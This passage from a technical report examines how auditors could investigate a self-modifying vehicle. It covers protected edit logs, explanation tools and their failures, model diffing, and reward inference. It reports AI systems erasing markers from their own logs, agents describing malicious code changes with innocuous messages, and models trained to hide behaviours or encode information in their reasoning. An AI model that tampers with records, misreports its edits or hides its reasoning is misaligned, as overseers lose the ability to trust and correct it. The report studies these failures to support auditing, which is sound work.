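Everything described so far depends on records that the vehicle has not changed, but a system that edits its own code may change them. Version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, removed the markers from its own record of tool use. In the audit with Luna, 30 per cent of the findings for that system concerned recording. An edit that shortens the log to save space would destroy the same evidence, even if it was not meant to deceive.

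The natural solution is to keep the log where the vehicle can't edit it. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-editing software agent built on this principle. The agent can rewrite its tools, instructions and procedure for making improvements. A protected layer holds the history, which the agent can only add to. A separate program, the guardian, must approve each new version before it runs. If the agent returns to an earlier version, the record of the abandoned one remains. With the success-story algorithm, by contrast, a reversed edit could disappear before the audit.

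Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that the protected layer doesn't make the edits any better. Their default guardian checks only that the new version builds. Edit 19 would build, so a guardian like this would approve it, and the log would record the approval. The protected layer also contains about 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1,000 in the agent's starting policy, and an error in the layer's code could weaken the protection.

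Nakajima goes further and makes the log the basis of the whole system. The program derives its current state by applying the logged events in order, so a change to its rules takes effect only once it is in the log. This should leave fewer gaps than a log that engineers add afterwards. However, the system can't yet condense long histories, so it must replay them in full. Replay can also reproduce only the record of a braking command, not the braking itself, because actions in the outside world happen only once.

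A log should also record what happened separately from what the system reported. Khan and Kumar K S examined 45 working sessions with coding agents. Of 3,548 attempted changes to files, 40 never succeeded, so a log of attempts alone would have included edits that were never made. In 57.8 per cent of the tasks that agents marked as complete after changing code, there was no check between the edit and the claim. An entry that reads "edit 47 passed validation" is therefore weak evidence unless the test results are stored with it.

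Keeping only recent entries would not work well either. In those sessions, 48.1 per cent of the data lay beyond a window of 2 mebibytes, a limit the researchers took from existing monitoring tools. Edit 19 happened 45 edits before the crash, so a short log would lose it before the later edits.

Their log stores no code or message text, partly because raw records can contain passwords and similar secrets, which turned up in 16 of the 45 sessions. This makes the log safe to share, but the limitation matters more for vehicles, which would need a second, private store for the code itself.

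Even a complete log that the vehicle cannot alter has limits. If the vehicle can edit the code that turns sensor signals into speeds and distances, the log will record any false measurements that code produces. The log may also miss changes made only in working memory, as well as changes to the weights unless someone arranged to save them. Whoever owns the log can also delay access to it. The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case waited years for data held on Tesla's servers, which the car could not alter.

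Depositing the hashes with a regulator or an insurer would solve part of this problem. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the delivery vehicle's 64 edits would need about 2 kilobytes. Neither the vehicle nor its manufacturer could then alter or remove an old version without detection. If every vehicle in a fleet deposited its hashes, an auditor tracing a copied edit could check them against the surviving archives. The auditor would then see that a scrapped vehicle's history was missing before blaming another vehicle, although the hashes could not restore the lost code.

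## Tests of tools that explain a single driving decision

An auditor who has recovered version 64 from a reliable log still has to work out why it drove as it did. Reading the code is enough to understand the fixed rules but not the neural network. Researchers have built tools that relate a single decision, such as one press of the brake, to what the vehicle sensed at that moment. Most of these tools work on any program that turns inputs into outputs, so they should work on one fixed version of a self-modifying vehicle, though nobody seems to have tried.

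### Dividing a decision among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for one output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members, treating the inputs as the team and the output as the winnings.

Suppose there are n inputs, and C is any group of them. Let v(C) be the program's average output when the inputs in C keep their actual values and the others vary as they do in some set of comparison data. The share of input i is then

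φᵢ = Σ [|C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(C and i) − v(C)]

The sum covers every group C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of inputs in the group. The last bracket is the difference that input i makes when it joins the group. The bracket before it is a weight that makes the result an average over all the orders in which the inputs could join.

With two inputs, both weights are one half. Suppose the delivery vehicle brakes fully (an output of 1) when the gap to the van is short and closing fast, and doesn't brake otherwise (0). In the comparison data, the gap is short 20 per cent of the time and closing fast half of the time, and the two conditions are independent. Both conditions hold at the moment under investigation. The average output is 0.1 with neither input fixed, 0.5 with only the gap fixed, 0.2 with only the closing speed fixed, and 1 with both fixed.

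- share of the gap: ½ × (0.5 − 0.1) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6
- share of the closing speed: ½ × (0.2 − 0.1) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3

The shares add up to 0.9, the difference between the actual output and the average. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) explains that Shapley's allocation is the only one that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to this difference, inputs that contribute equally get equal shares, an input that never makes a difference gets nothing, and each input's share for a sum of two outputs is the sum of its shares for the separate outputs.

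The vehicle needed both conditions in order to brake, but the gap gets twice as large a share as the closing speed because short gaps are rarer in the comparison data. If the data came from city traffic, where gaps are short 80 per cent of the time, the same program at the same moment would give the gap 0.15 and the closing speed 0.45. The shares depend on the comparison data, so an auditor has to report both. Each side in a lawsuit could otherwise present shares based on data chosen to suit its case, without disclosing that choice.

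The number of groups doubles with every added input, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Rachum and colleagues put the limit for one exact method at about 20 inputs. A camera image has far more, so tools for images have to approximate.

### Imitating the program with a simpler one

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, fits a simple formula to the program's behaviour around one decision:

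1. It makes many altered copies of the inputs.
2. It runs the program on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results.

For braking, the formula might be

brake ≈ b₀ + b₁ × gap + b₂ × closing speed

The fit minimizes the weighted sum of squared differences between the program's output and the formula's. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ are the explanation.

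The fitted coefficients depend on how much the altered copies of the input differ from the original. Suppose the vehicle brakes whenever the gap is below 10 metres, and the actual gap is 5 metres. If the gap in the copies differs by at most 1 metre, the vehicle brakes in all of them and the gap's coefficient is zero. If it differs by up to 10 metres, the vehicle doesn't brake in some of them and the coefficient is negative. Both fits correctly describe the range they cover, but someone who saw only the narrow one might conclude that the gap didn't matter.

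LIME's formula is a surrogate model that holds only near one decision. VIPER, which Osbert Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, fits a surrogate to the whole policy. This surrogate is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. VIPER lets the tree drive, looks up what the original policy would have done in each situation the tree got into, and fits a new tree to the enlarged data, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. If the tree were fitted only to the original policy's trips, it would have no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

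An auditor could read a single braking decision as a path through the tree, such as "the gap is under 10 metres and closing fast, so brake". That path explains the vehicle's decision only if the tree's output matches the vehicle's action in that situation.

### Highlighting pixels and changing the scene

A saliency map colours each part of an image by how much it affects the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) illustrates this with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so the explanation changes whenever the weights do.

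A counterfactual explanation describes a similar situation in which the program would have acted differently. An example for the delivery vehicle could be "it would not have braked if the gap had been 11 metres". An auditor can check that claim directly by running the program with the larger gap, but has no such direct test for a share of 0.6.

### Tests that narrowed the early claims

Saliency maps often look convincing because they highlight objects that a person would also notice. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. They did this for all the weights at once, for one layer after another until every layer was random, and for single layers with the others left unchanged. A map that barely changes can't help anyone find a fault in the network.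 They also compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from these methods did not depend on the network's weights or the training data. Such a map can still trace the outline of a van, as an edge detector would, and an investigator might mistake the map for proof that the network had recognised the van.

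A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), shows that the result of the random-weights test depends on the images. It uses images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label, so that the right answer is known. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient method both passed this modified test. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights, including a version of SHAP for neural networks.

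The checks are still in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to networks that locate objects in images, a task that driving systems also perform. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the random-weights test to a new image classifier and treats the low similarity between the maps as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. The test can show only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map could still highlight the wrong thing.

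In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how people had used saliency maps to explain programs trained by reinforcement learning, and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They then turned such explanations into predictions and tested them for three kinds of map by changing Atari games and checking whether the predictions held. They concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining. Someone who sees a bright patch over the van and concludes that the vehicle braked for the van could test this in a driving simulator by removing the van and running the scene again.

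LIME and SHAP have a different weakness. Both run the program on altered inputs, many of which don't resemble real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that exploit this (*Fooling LIME and SHAP*, 2019). Each classifier checks whether an input looks real. If it does, the classifier applies a discriminatory rule, such as deciding by race. Otherwise it applies a harmless rule, so the explanation mostly reflects the harmless rule. One of their tests used COMPAS, a set of criminal records that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence.

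A vehicle could mislead these tools without anyone intending it. Its code might sensibly tell it to slow down gently whenever the sensor readings are physically implausible. An altered copy that puts a parked van 2 metres ahead of a vehicle doing 100 km/h might trigger that rule. The explanation would then partly describe the response to broken sensors rather than the decision under investigation.

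The tools can also disagree. Suh, Li and colleagues (2024), in *More Questions than Answers?*, added SHAP and LIME to a program that helps security analysts judge whether Python files contain machine learning. SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong evidence for the classification while LIME marked it as strong evidence against. The analysts were confused, and some expected the explanations to correct the classifier's mistakes by themselves. These are early impressions from demonstrations, not a formal evaluation. Some disagreement is expected because the two methods measure different things. In the braking example, SHAP gives the gap a share of 0.6, while a narrow LIME fit could give it zero.

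### A self-driving car with built-in explanations

These tools explain a finished program from the outside. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2026), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues from MIT, Harvard and the self-driving company Motional instead rebuilt part of an experimental planner, the software that chooses a car's path. Co-author Momchil Tomov, an engineer at Motional, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that this earlier version of the planner had "notable gaps", which the explanations could help to identify.

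The original planner considers 146 possible paths at a time. Its last layer gives each path a reward based on how closely it resembles what a human driver would do, and the car follows the path with the highest reward. The planner learned this reward from 80 hours of expert driving, using a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

The new design, CW-Net, replaces the last layer with two. A concept layer scores each path on eight or ten concepts, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist", and a new reward layer calculates the reward from those scores. The researchers trained these layers to match the concept labels and to choose the same paths as the old planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged. On a standard driving benchmark, its results differed from the old planner's by less than 1 per cent.

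The reward layer receives only the concept scores, so whatever makes one path win must pass through them. Kenny and colleagues therefore call the explanations causally faithful. This doesn't guarantee that each score measures the concept it is named after. On data held back from training, the concept layer was right 54 per cent of the time on average, and when it detected a concept, it was right only 23 per cent of the time. It almost never recognised cyclists correctly. Yet the car drove as well as before in the benchmark, so some scores probably carry information that their names don't describe. For example, a score called "Approaching stopped vehicle" could have made the car brake while responding to something else.

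The team then watched how a safety driver reacted to surprises on a private track. In one case the car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone, and the driver blamed the zone. The display showed a high score for "Close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from the parked vehicles, the score fell and the car drove on. However, the team used a different design for this concept. The concept layer ran alongside the original reward layer and had no effect on the driving, so the causal guarantee doesn't cover this case.

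In another case, the car stopped next to a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the score for approaching a stopped vehicle peaked just before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone and the car still stopped in the same place, which ruled out the cone as the cause. A more direct test of whether the high score caused the stops would be to hold it low and run the planner again.

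The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the cyclist score stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed this and began the tests at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the planner was not set up to receive data about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate safety system had applied the brakes. The low score accurately described the planner but could not explain the stop.

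### What people learned from the explanations

Kenny and colleagues showed recordings of the three cases to nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. Participants chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something were different. They then saw the recording again with the concept scores and answered again. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved at choosing the reason, though becoming more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one also counted as improvement. This result isn't surprising, because the study had no comparison group and the display practically named one of the two reasons. A more informative result is that people whose understanding improved also tended to make better predictions.

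A larger experiment did have a comparison group. The researchers recruited 100 people online and analysed the answers of 99, of whom 51 saw concept scores and 48 saw the car's speed and steering. Everyone watched six surprising and six ordinary clips from Las Vegas. After each clip the screen went dark and they answered six questions about what the car had perceived, why it had acted that way and what it would do if the situation changed. The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Positive numbers favour the concept scores.

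| Question | Surprising clips | 95% confidence interval | Ordinary clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the car perceive? | 1.29 | 0.86 to 1.72 | 0.09 |
| Why did it act this way? | 1.00 | 0.58 to 1.41 | −0.51 |
| What would it do if…? | 0.61 | 0.20 to 1.01 | −0.14 |

For surprising clips, the effects are large on the first two questions and moderate on prediction, which matters most to a driver who may have to take over. For ordinary clips, the researchers found no significant differences and concluded that the explanations did no harm, which seems too confident. In groups of this size, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 0.51 only about once in 80 experiments. This difference missed significance only because the researchers rightly used a stricter threshold to account for making several comparisons. The explanations may have made ordinary driving somewhat harder to understand.

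For safety reasons, a person drove the car in all the Las Vegas clips while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers picked moments when the person's driving resembled the planner's earlier mistakes. The concept scores therefore can't have caused the stops that participants watched. The experiment shows that people can use such scores to form expectations about a car, but it doesn't test whether the scores were the real reasons for its actions.

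An auditor would also use this design differently from a driver. If a car stored its concept scores, the auditor would have a record, made at the time of the crash, of the only numbers that the planner's choice depended on. But a car that edits its own code could add another input to the reward layer, and the choice would then no longer depend on the scores alone. The auditor would therefore first have to check in the code that the layer still received only the scores.

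### What SHAP found in simulated braking

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA*, studied only braking, in the CARLA driving simulator. None of their policies was trained by reinforcement learning. A simple hand-written policy used fixed thresholds. The "reference" policy, also hand-written, calculated risk from the distance to the vehicle ahead, time to collision, relative speed and traffic density. The "distilled" policy learned to imitate the reference policy from its driving logs, using 14 inputs.

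For each policy and simulated town, the researchers trained a surrogate made of several hundred small decision trees to reproduce the logged braking, then applied SHAP to the surrogate rather than to the policy itself. For the reference policy, the most important inputs were distance, time to collision and relative speed, while the car's position in its lane hardly mattered. People wrote that policy, so its logic is known, and the ranking fits it. This is modest but useful evidence that the method can rank inputs correctly when they have clear meanings.

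The distilled policy is harder to interpret because it includes a safety fallback. In risky situations, the fallback uses the reference policy's logic to calculate a braking command, and the car follows whichever command is stronger.

| Distilled policy | Town10HD | Town05 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples with the fallback active | 78.55% | 0.084% |
| Samples with braking | 15.1% | 4.0% |
| Rank correlation with the reference policy's importances | 0.85 | 0.28 |
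| Inputs shared with the reference policy's top five | 4 | 3 |

In Town10HD, the two policies appear to brake for much the same reasons, but the fallback was active most of the time, so the comparison is partly between the reference policy and itself. In Town05, where the fallback was almost never active, the agreement is weak. Wang and colleagues conclude that Town05 shows more clearly what the policy learned. However, the weaker agreement may also come partly from driving in an unfamiliar town, since all the distilled policy's training data came from Town10HD.

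The surrogates' test scores (R²) are between 0.955 and 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit, but these figures average over all situations, and the car usually isn't braking. In Town05, the typical error for the distilled policy is 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. If nearly all of the error occurred in the 4 per cent of samples with braking, the typical error in those samples would be about 0.23, a third of the average braking command. The researchers also seem to have split the data at random, so a test sample could come from an instant just before or after a training sample. An auditor would want to know how well the surrogate fits the seconds before the crash, preferably with that whole trip left out of its training data.

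In Town05, the distilled policy's previous braking command also became one of its more important inputs. The explanation is then that the car braked partly because it had been braking a moment earlier. Even if that is true, it doesn't help an investigator, who would have to go back to when the braking began.

### Explaining a habit

Some faults don't show up in any single decision. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a music service that plays the same song for 10 per cent of requests. Each choice of the song may be reasonable, and only the pattern needs explaining. A vehicle's habit of following others closely could be similar, since the gap may be defensible at any one moment.

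They define a behaviour measure as any function that takes a policy and returns a number, with a higher number for a policy that shows the behaviour more strongly. Their measure for tailgating is

m(π) = average over a fixed set of close situations of [1 − probability that π slows down]

The measure is the average probability that the policy doesn't slow down. If the policy slows down with a probability of 0.9 in half of the situations and 0.3 in the rest, the measure is 0.4. Calculating it requires only the policy's choices in situations selected beforehand, without any new driving. An auditor could then ask why the average is high instead of why the vehicle didn't slow down at one particular moment.

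Rachum and colleagues demonstrate the idea on a simulated four-lane highway. The driving program received up to 0.4 points per time step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping right, and lost 1 point for a collision. It first learned to slow down and keep right, which raised its survival rate from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the extra speed added more points than the crashes took away. To measure this behavior, the researchers chose six situations in which steering or accelerating had led to a crash two steps later, and tracked how likely the program was to take those actions as training went on.

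They have not yet built a tool that explains such a number, but they describe how three existing methods could be adapted. One would use Shapley values to show how much each input contributes to the habit, and another would find the smallest change to the policy that reduces it. The choice of situations is the main weakness. If a policy never gets into one of them, its response there may be arbitrary and unrelated to how it really drives. Someone who wanted a low score for tailgating could also choose situations that produce one.

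### Explanations for systems that adapt

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, tested four tools for producing counterfactual explanations of a self-adaptive system, which is one that changes its behaviour as its surroundings change. Their system is a reinforcement-learning program that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated sharing scheme. For each decision, the tools look for a similar situation in which the program would have acted differently. A self-adaptive system need not rewrite its code, so it is only loosely comparable to the delivery vehicle.

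All four tools found a situation in which the action would change for 99 of 100 decisions. This was not a demanding test, because any change of action counted, presumably including moving seven bicycles instead of six. The tool that generates situations with a neural network took less than a millisecond per explanation after many hours of training, but 18 per cent of its situations were impossible, such as a station holding more bicycles than it has room for. The other tools search among situations that the simulator can reach, so they produced only possible ones, but they took between 35 seconds and about three minutes per explanation.

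One of these, RACCER-Rewind, looks for a different series of past actions that would have led to another decision. That suits a crash investigation, where investigators may want to know what the vehicle should have done ten seconds earlier. The tools' explanations were not simple, though, because the program has 38 inputs and even the tool that changed the fewest altered about 12 on average. Gajcin and colleagues have not tested whether people find the explanations useful.

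A vehicle might also explain itself. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies and ranked approaches on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2, a system recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. At level 5, it can explain all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to anyone who needs to know. No working system was above level 2, and researchers had no agreed way to judge an explanation's quality. For a self-modifying vehicle, the code that writes the explanations would need the same protection as the edit log, since an edit could change the explanations without changing the driving.

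### Edit 19 leaves every explanation unchanged

Edit 19 changed the delivery vehicle's logger but not its driving policy, so the versions before and after it produce the same braking command from the same inputs. With the same comparison data, SHAP assigns 0.6 to the gap and 0.3 to the closing speed in both versions. LIME fits the same formula to the same altered copies, and a saliency map highlights the same pixels. The counterfactual gap is still 11 metres, and the same decision tree fits both versions. Better tools of this kind would not reveal the edit, because even a perfect explanation of the braking would be the same for both versions.

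If the network kept training with the edited logger, the explanations might eventually change, but only after the driving changed. Edit 47 did change the driving. An explanation of a hard brake under version 64 would correctly point to the short gap, but the same explanation could fit the original program if a van had cut in front of the car.

The auditor could instead apply the same tools to the evaluator. If the auditor compared a shift with four hard brakes to one of the same length with none, SHAP would attribute −20 points to the braking under the original logger and 0 under the edited one. But an explanation of the braking gives no reason to suspect the evaluator, and an auditor who already suspected it could find the altered threshold more quickly by reading its code.

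## Tests of methods that explain a change or infer an objective

An auditor has to explain a difference between two versions to find out why version 64 leaves such short gaps, and work out what the system was optimising to find out why it kept that version. Most of the recent research on these problems uses language models, and none of the experiments below involved a vehicle. Their results apply most directly to a language model that edits a vehicle's code. Methods for examining a network's internals might also work on a driving network, but that would need testing.

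### Explaining the difference between two versions

Tools such as SHAP and LIME explain one version at a time. They show what influences the new version's decisions, but the old version may have had the same influences. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that such tools therefore can't explain a change in behaviour. Explaining both versions and comparing the results is better, but they consider that insufficient too. A network's internals change in many ways during training, and many of those changes may be unrelated to the behaviour under investigation.

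They start with a measure of behaviour, B, and calculate

ΔB = B(new version) − B(old version)

If the size of ΔB exceeds a threshold suited to the measure and its use, the behaviour has shifted. An explanation of the shift has to take account of the old version, the new version and whatever turned one into the other.

Suppose a variant of the delivery vehicle in which the network trains for a week with the edited logger, and the original logger's count of hard brakes rises from 4 to 9 a shift. The rise of 5 exceeds the threshold of 2, so it needs explaining. Ciaperoni and colleagues set ten requirements for the explanation, which the last column applies to this vehicle.

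| Requirement | What it asks for | In the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | Both versions face the same test | The same simulated shifts and the original logger |
| Localization | The explanation says where the change lies | Particular layers of the network |
| Contrastive relevance | It sets aside differences that also appear when behaviour stays the same | Ignore layers that change as much in weeks with normal braking |
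| Robustness | The finding survives small variations | Other routes and repeated training runs |
| Specificity | A placebo update doesn't have the same effect | A week's training with the original logger |
| Causal verifiability | Altering the suspected factor alters the behaviour | Put the old network's signals into the new one |
| Operability | Someone can use the finding to correct the behaviour | Change the training data |
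| Onset localization | It says when the factor first appeared | Examine the weights saved each night |
| Traceability | Each claim links to its evidence | Keep the weights, settings and test routes |
| Clarity and calibrated claims | Readers can tell a correlation from a tested cause | Say which layers the auditor only compared |

The placebo may be the most useful of these for a vehicle. If the school term began that week, busier roads could have made any network brake harder, and the auditor might wrongly blame the edited logger. To separate the two effects, the auditor could train a second copy of the old network in the same conditions but with the original logger. After a crash, this is possible only if someone saved the weights from the start of the week, the training code, and enough data to recreate the conditions.

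### An experiment with bad medical advice

Ciaperoni and colleagues illustrate the requirements by training language models on bad medical advice. They gave a small model (half a billion parameters) 93 descriptions of urgent medical problems before and after the training, and counted how often it recommended urgent care. It did so in 27 cases (29.0 per cent) before the training and 10 (10.8 per cent) afterwards. A placebo model trained the same way on correct advice showed no significant change.

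For one question, feature attribution on the new model alone gave the most weight to the word "headache". Comparing the two models showed that "mild" had gained the most weight, and this result held when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds. The new model had apparently learned to treat "mild" as a reason to wait.

The researchers then compared how the two models represented the same questions at each of their 24 layers, and found that they differed most at the third-to-last. To test whether this layer mattered, they replaced the new model's signals there with the old model's while the new model wrote its answers. Its rate of recommending urgent care rose by 11.8 points, nearly two-thirds of the original drop. The same replacement at an early layer had no significant effect. Putting the new model's signals into the old one lowered the old model's rate by 18.3 points,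 which reproduced the whole drop.

This is good evidence that the difference passes through that layer, but weaker evidence that it begins there. A late layer carries the results of most of the network's calculations, so replacing its signals could restore the old answer wherever the change began. In the extreme case, which Ciaperoni and colleagues recognise, replacing the last layer's signals trivially reproduces the old model's output. In three larger models, their similarity measure picked out that last layer. They switched to another measure, but in two of the models they did not use the layer it ranked first. Those choices are reasonable in an illustration, but in court the other side would ask how many layers the auditor had tried.

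Another analysis used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal signals into features that people can try to label. Eight of the 20 features that changed most had become weaker, and none of those eight was among the 20 strongest features of the new model. One of the eight had responded to acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures. An investigator who examined only the new model would therefore have missed these losses. Similarly, if a driving network stopped responding to brake lights, a list of its strongest features wouldn't show the loss.

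Investigators can compare models' answers even when they can't see inside the models. In one such test, researchers added the words "but it's probably something serious" to each description. An original model with 8 billion parameters recommended urgent care significantly more often with these words, while the version trained on bad advice hardly responded to them. A placebo model trained on creative writing didn't respond significantly either, so the medical training may not explain the difference.

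Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that the loss of sensitivity was not specific to the medical training, but the figures support only the weaker conclusion that this test can't determine whether it was. The words raised the rate by 3.2 points less in the medical model than in the placebo, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12.9 points less to 7.5 points more.

### Comparing the features of two networks

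Model diffing looks for the differences between two networks' internal features directly. A common tool for this is the crosscoder, which learns one list of features for both networks. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains how it works and where it goes wrong. Let a be the old network's signals for some input and b the new network's signals for the same input. The crosscoder approximates them as

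a ≈ f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + …

b ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here f₁ is the strength of the first feature, and u₁ and v₁ are the patterns of signals that represent it in the old and new networks. If u₁ is zero, the feature seems to exist only in the new network. Training balances the accuracy of the approximation against a penalty that grows with the number and size of the features.

The penalty can produce false findings. Suppose a feature for brake lights is always fully active and has a true length of 0.1 in the old network and 1 in the new one, and the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus 0.2 times the length it records. For the old network, recording the true length adds a penalty of 0.02, while recording zero adds a squared error of only 0.01, so the crosscoder records zero, which the paper calls complete shrinkage. For the new network, it records 0.9. An auditor would conclude that the update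 had created a response to brake lights, when it had strengthened an existing one.

Another error, latent decoupling, occurs when the old network represents the same concept with a different combination of features. The old network might represent a braking van with one feature for vans and another for brake lights. If the crosscoder uses a single feature for braking vans in the new network, that feature can look new even though both networks represent braking vans.

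*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) presents a crosscoder designed to find the small changes that narrow training causes. In all ten test models, it found a feature that influenced the behaviour the training had produced. The older methods did so in four to six models. The perfect result could be partly luck, because a method that works on 75% of models would still succeed on all ten in about one of every 18 such tests.

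The paper reports a false-positive rate of zero for these results, but it counts a false positive when a method finds no causal feature, which is usually called a miss. In most cases, the top-ranked feature was the only candidate that affected the behaviour when the researchers altered it, so an auditor would have to test each candidate before concluding that it caused the behaviour. Reassuringly, no features stood out when the researchers compared models with no meaningful difference.

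The two networks being compared usually have the same design, but an edit could add layers to a vehicle's network or replace it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extend the method to networks with different designs. They recommend it for finding differences nobody had thought to look for, and say other methods must then confirm them.

Model diffing would also miss edit 19 itself. It could show what the network learned in the following weeks, but not that the network learned it because the braking penalty was missing.

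### Why driving doesn't reveal the reward

Inferring the reward from how the vehicle drives is difficult. One reason is that designers can add a potential-based bonus to the reward without changing the best policy, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved. An auditor therefore can't tell from the best policy whether the bonus was there.

Suppose a vehicle can travel from a depot to a customer over a bridge or through a market. Reward A deducts a point for each minute. Reward B adds a bonus based on potentials of −5 at the bridge, 5 at the market, and 0 at the depot and the customer, with no discounting.

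| Part of the trip | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to bridge | −2 | −7 |
| Bridge to customer | −2 | 3 |
| **Total over the bridge** | **−4** | **−4** |
| Depot to market | −3 | 2 |
| Market to customer | −3 | −8 |
| **Total through the market** | **−6** | **−6** |

A vehicle that maximises its total reward takes the bridge under either reward, even though Reward B seems to punish driving to the bridge and favour driving to the market. An auditor therefore can't tell from its trips which reward it has. By itself this ambiguity is fairly harmless, because the two rewards would also lead to the same choice if roadworks changed the travel times.

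An auditor who doesn't know how the vehicle plans can't tell its reward from its route alone. A vehicle that looked only one step ahead would take the bridge under reward A and the market under reward B. If the logs show it going through the market, it might have reward B and plan badly, plan well with some other reward that favours the market, or have reward A but choose the route with the lowest total reward because of a sign error. An engineer would need to fix the planning in the first case, the reward in the second and the sign in the third.

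Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that nobody can uniquely split a policy into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into the policy. Watching the policy in more environments doesn't help, because a different planner can always account for what it does.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. For example, a planner that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward, and the second description is only slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a reasonable preference for simplicity can't distinguish the true explanation from others that would lead to very bad outcomes if acted on. They conclude that investigators need assumptions about what counts as good planning, and that observation alone can't supply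 them. Motional's experimental planner, which learned its reward from expert drivers, also depended on such assumptions about how people drive.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring what people want. An auditor of a vehicle may have more evidence, since the acceptance rule and the evaluator are ordinary code. Their argument applies more strongly to the parts whose goals nobody wrote down, such as the trained driving network or a language model that proposes edits.

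### Audits with a planted answer

Researchers can plant a hidden tendency in a model and test whether investigators find it. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious, and trained the models not to confess them. They then gave an AI agent different auditing tools to investigate the models and compared how often it succeeded.

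Some tools that did well when tested alone did not help the agent much, which Conmy and colleagues call a tool-to-agent gap. This gap is a reason for caution about the model-diffing results, because an investigator may find the right feature without recognising what it means. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the suspect model. For a vehicle, the nearest equivalent would be a program that generated many different traffic scenes and flagged odd driving.

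Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour, and stronger training against confession made auditing harder. An investigator wouldn't know in advance which kind of model they had, or whether it had a hidden behaviour at all. A benchmark in which every model has a hidden behaviour can't show how often an investigator would accuse a model that has none.

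### What a system writes about its own edits

A language model that edits a vehicle's code could describe each change in a commit message, the short note that programmers usually save with a change. The message for edit 19 might read "Adjust braking threshold to reduce false alarms". That would be a sensible reason if the logger had been too sensitive, so the message alone wouldn't show whether the edit was a repair or tampering.

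Agents sometimes write misleading messages about their code changes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found malicious changes by OpenAI's agents with innocuous descriptions such as "isolated diagnostics". Another language model then summarised one of these cases without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. An auditor should compare each message, and any summary a model writes, with the code it describes.

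Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought. An auditor could learn much more from this than from a commit message if the reasoning reflected how the model reached its decision. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it may not:

- The model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification. Researchers test for this by giving the model a hint that changes its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint.
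- The model may need to write text in order to work out the answer, although the words don't describe the calculation. Researchers alter or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether performance suffers as expected.
- The model may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers paraphrase the reasoning and check whether the model then does worse.

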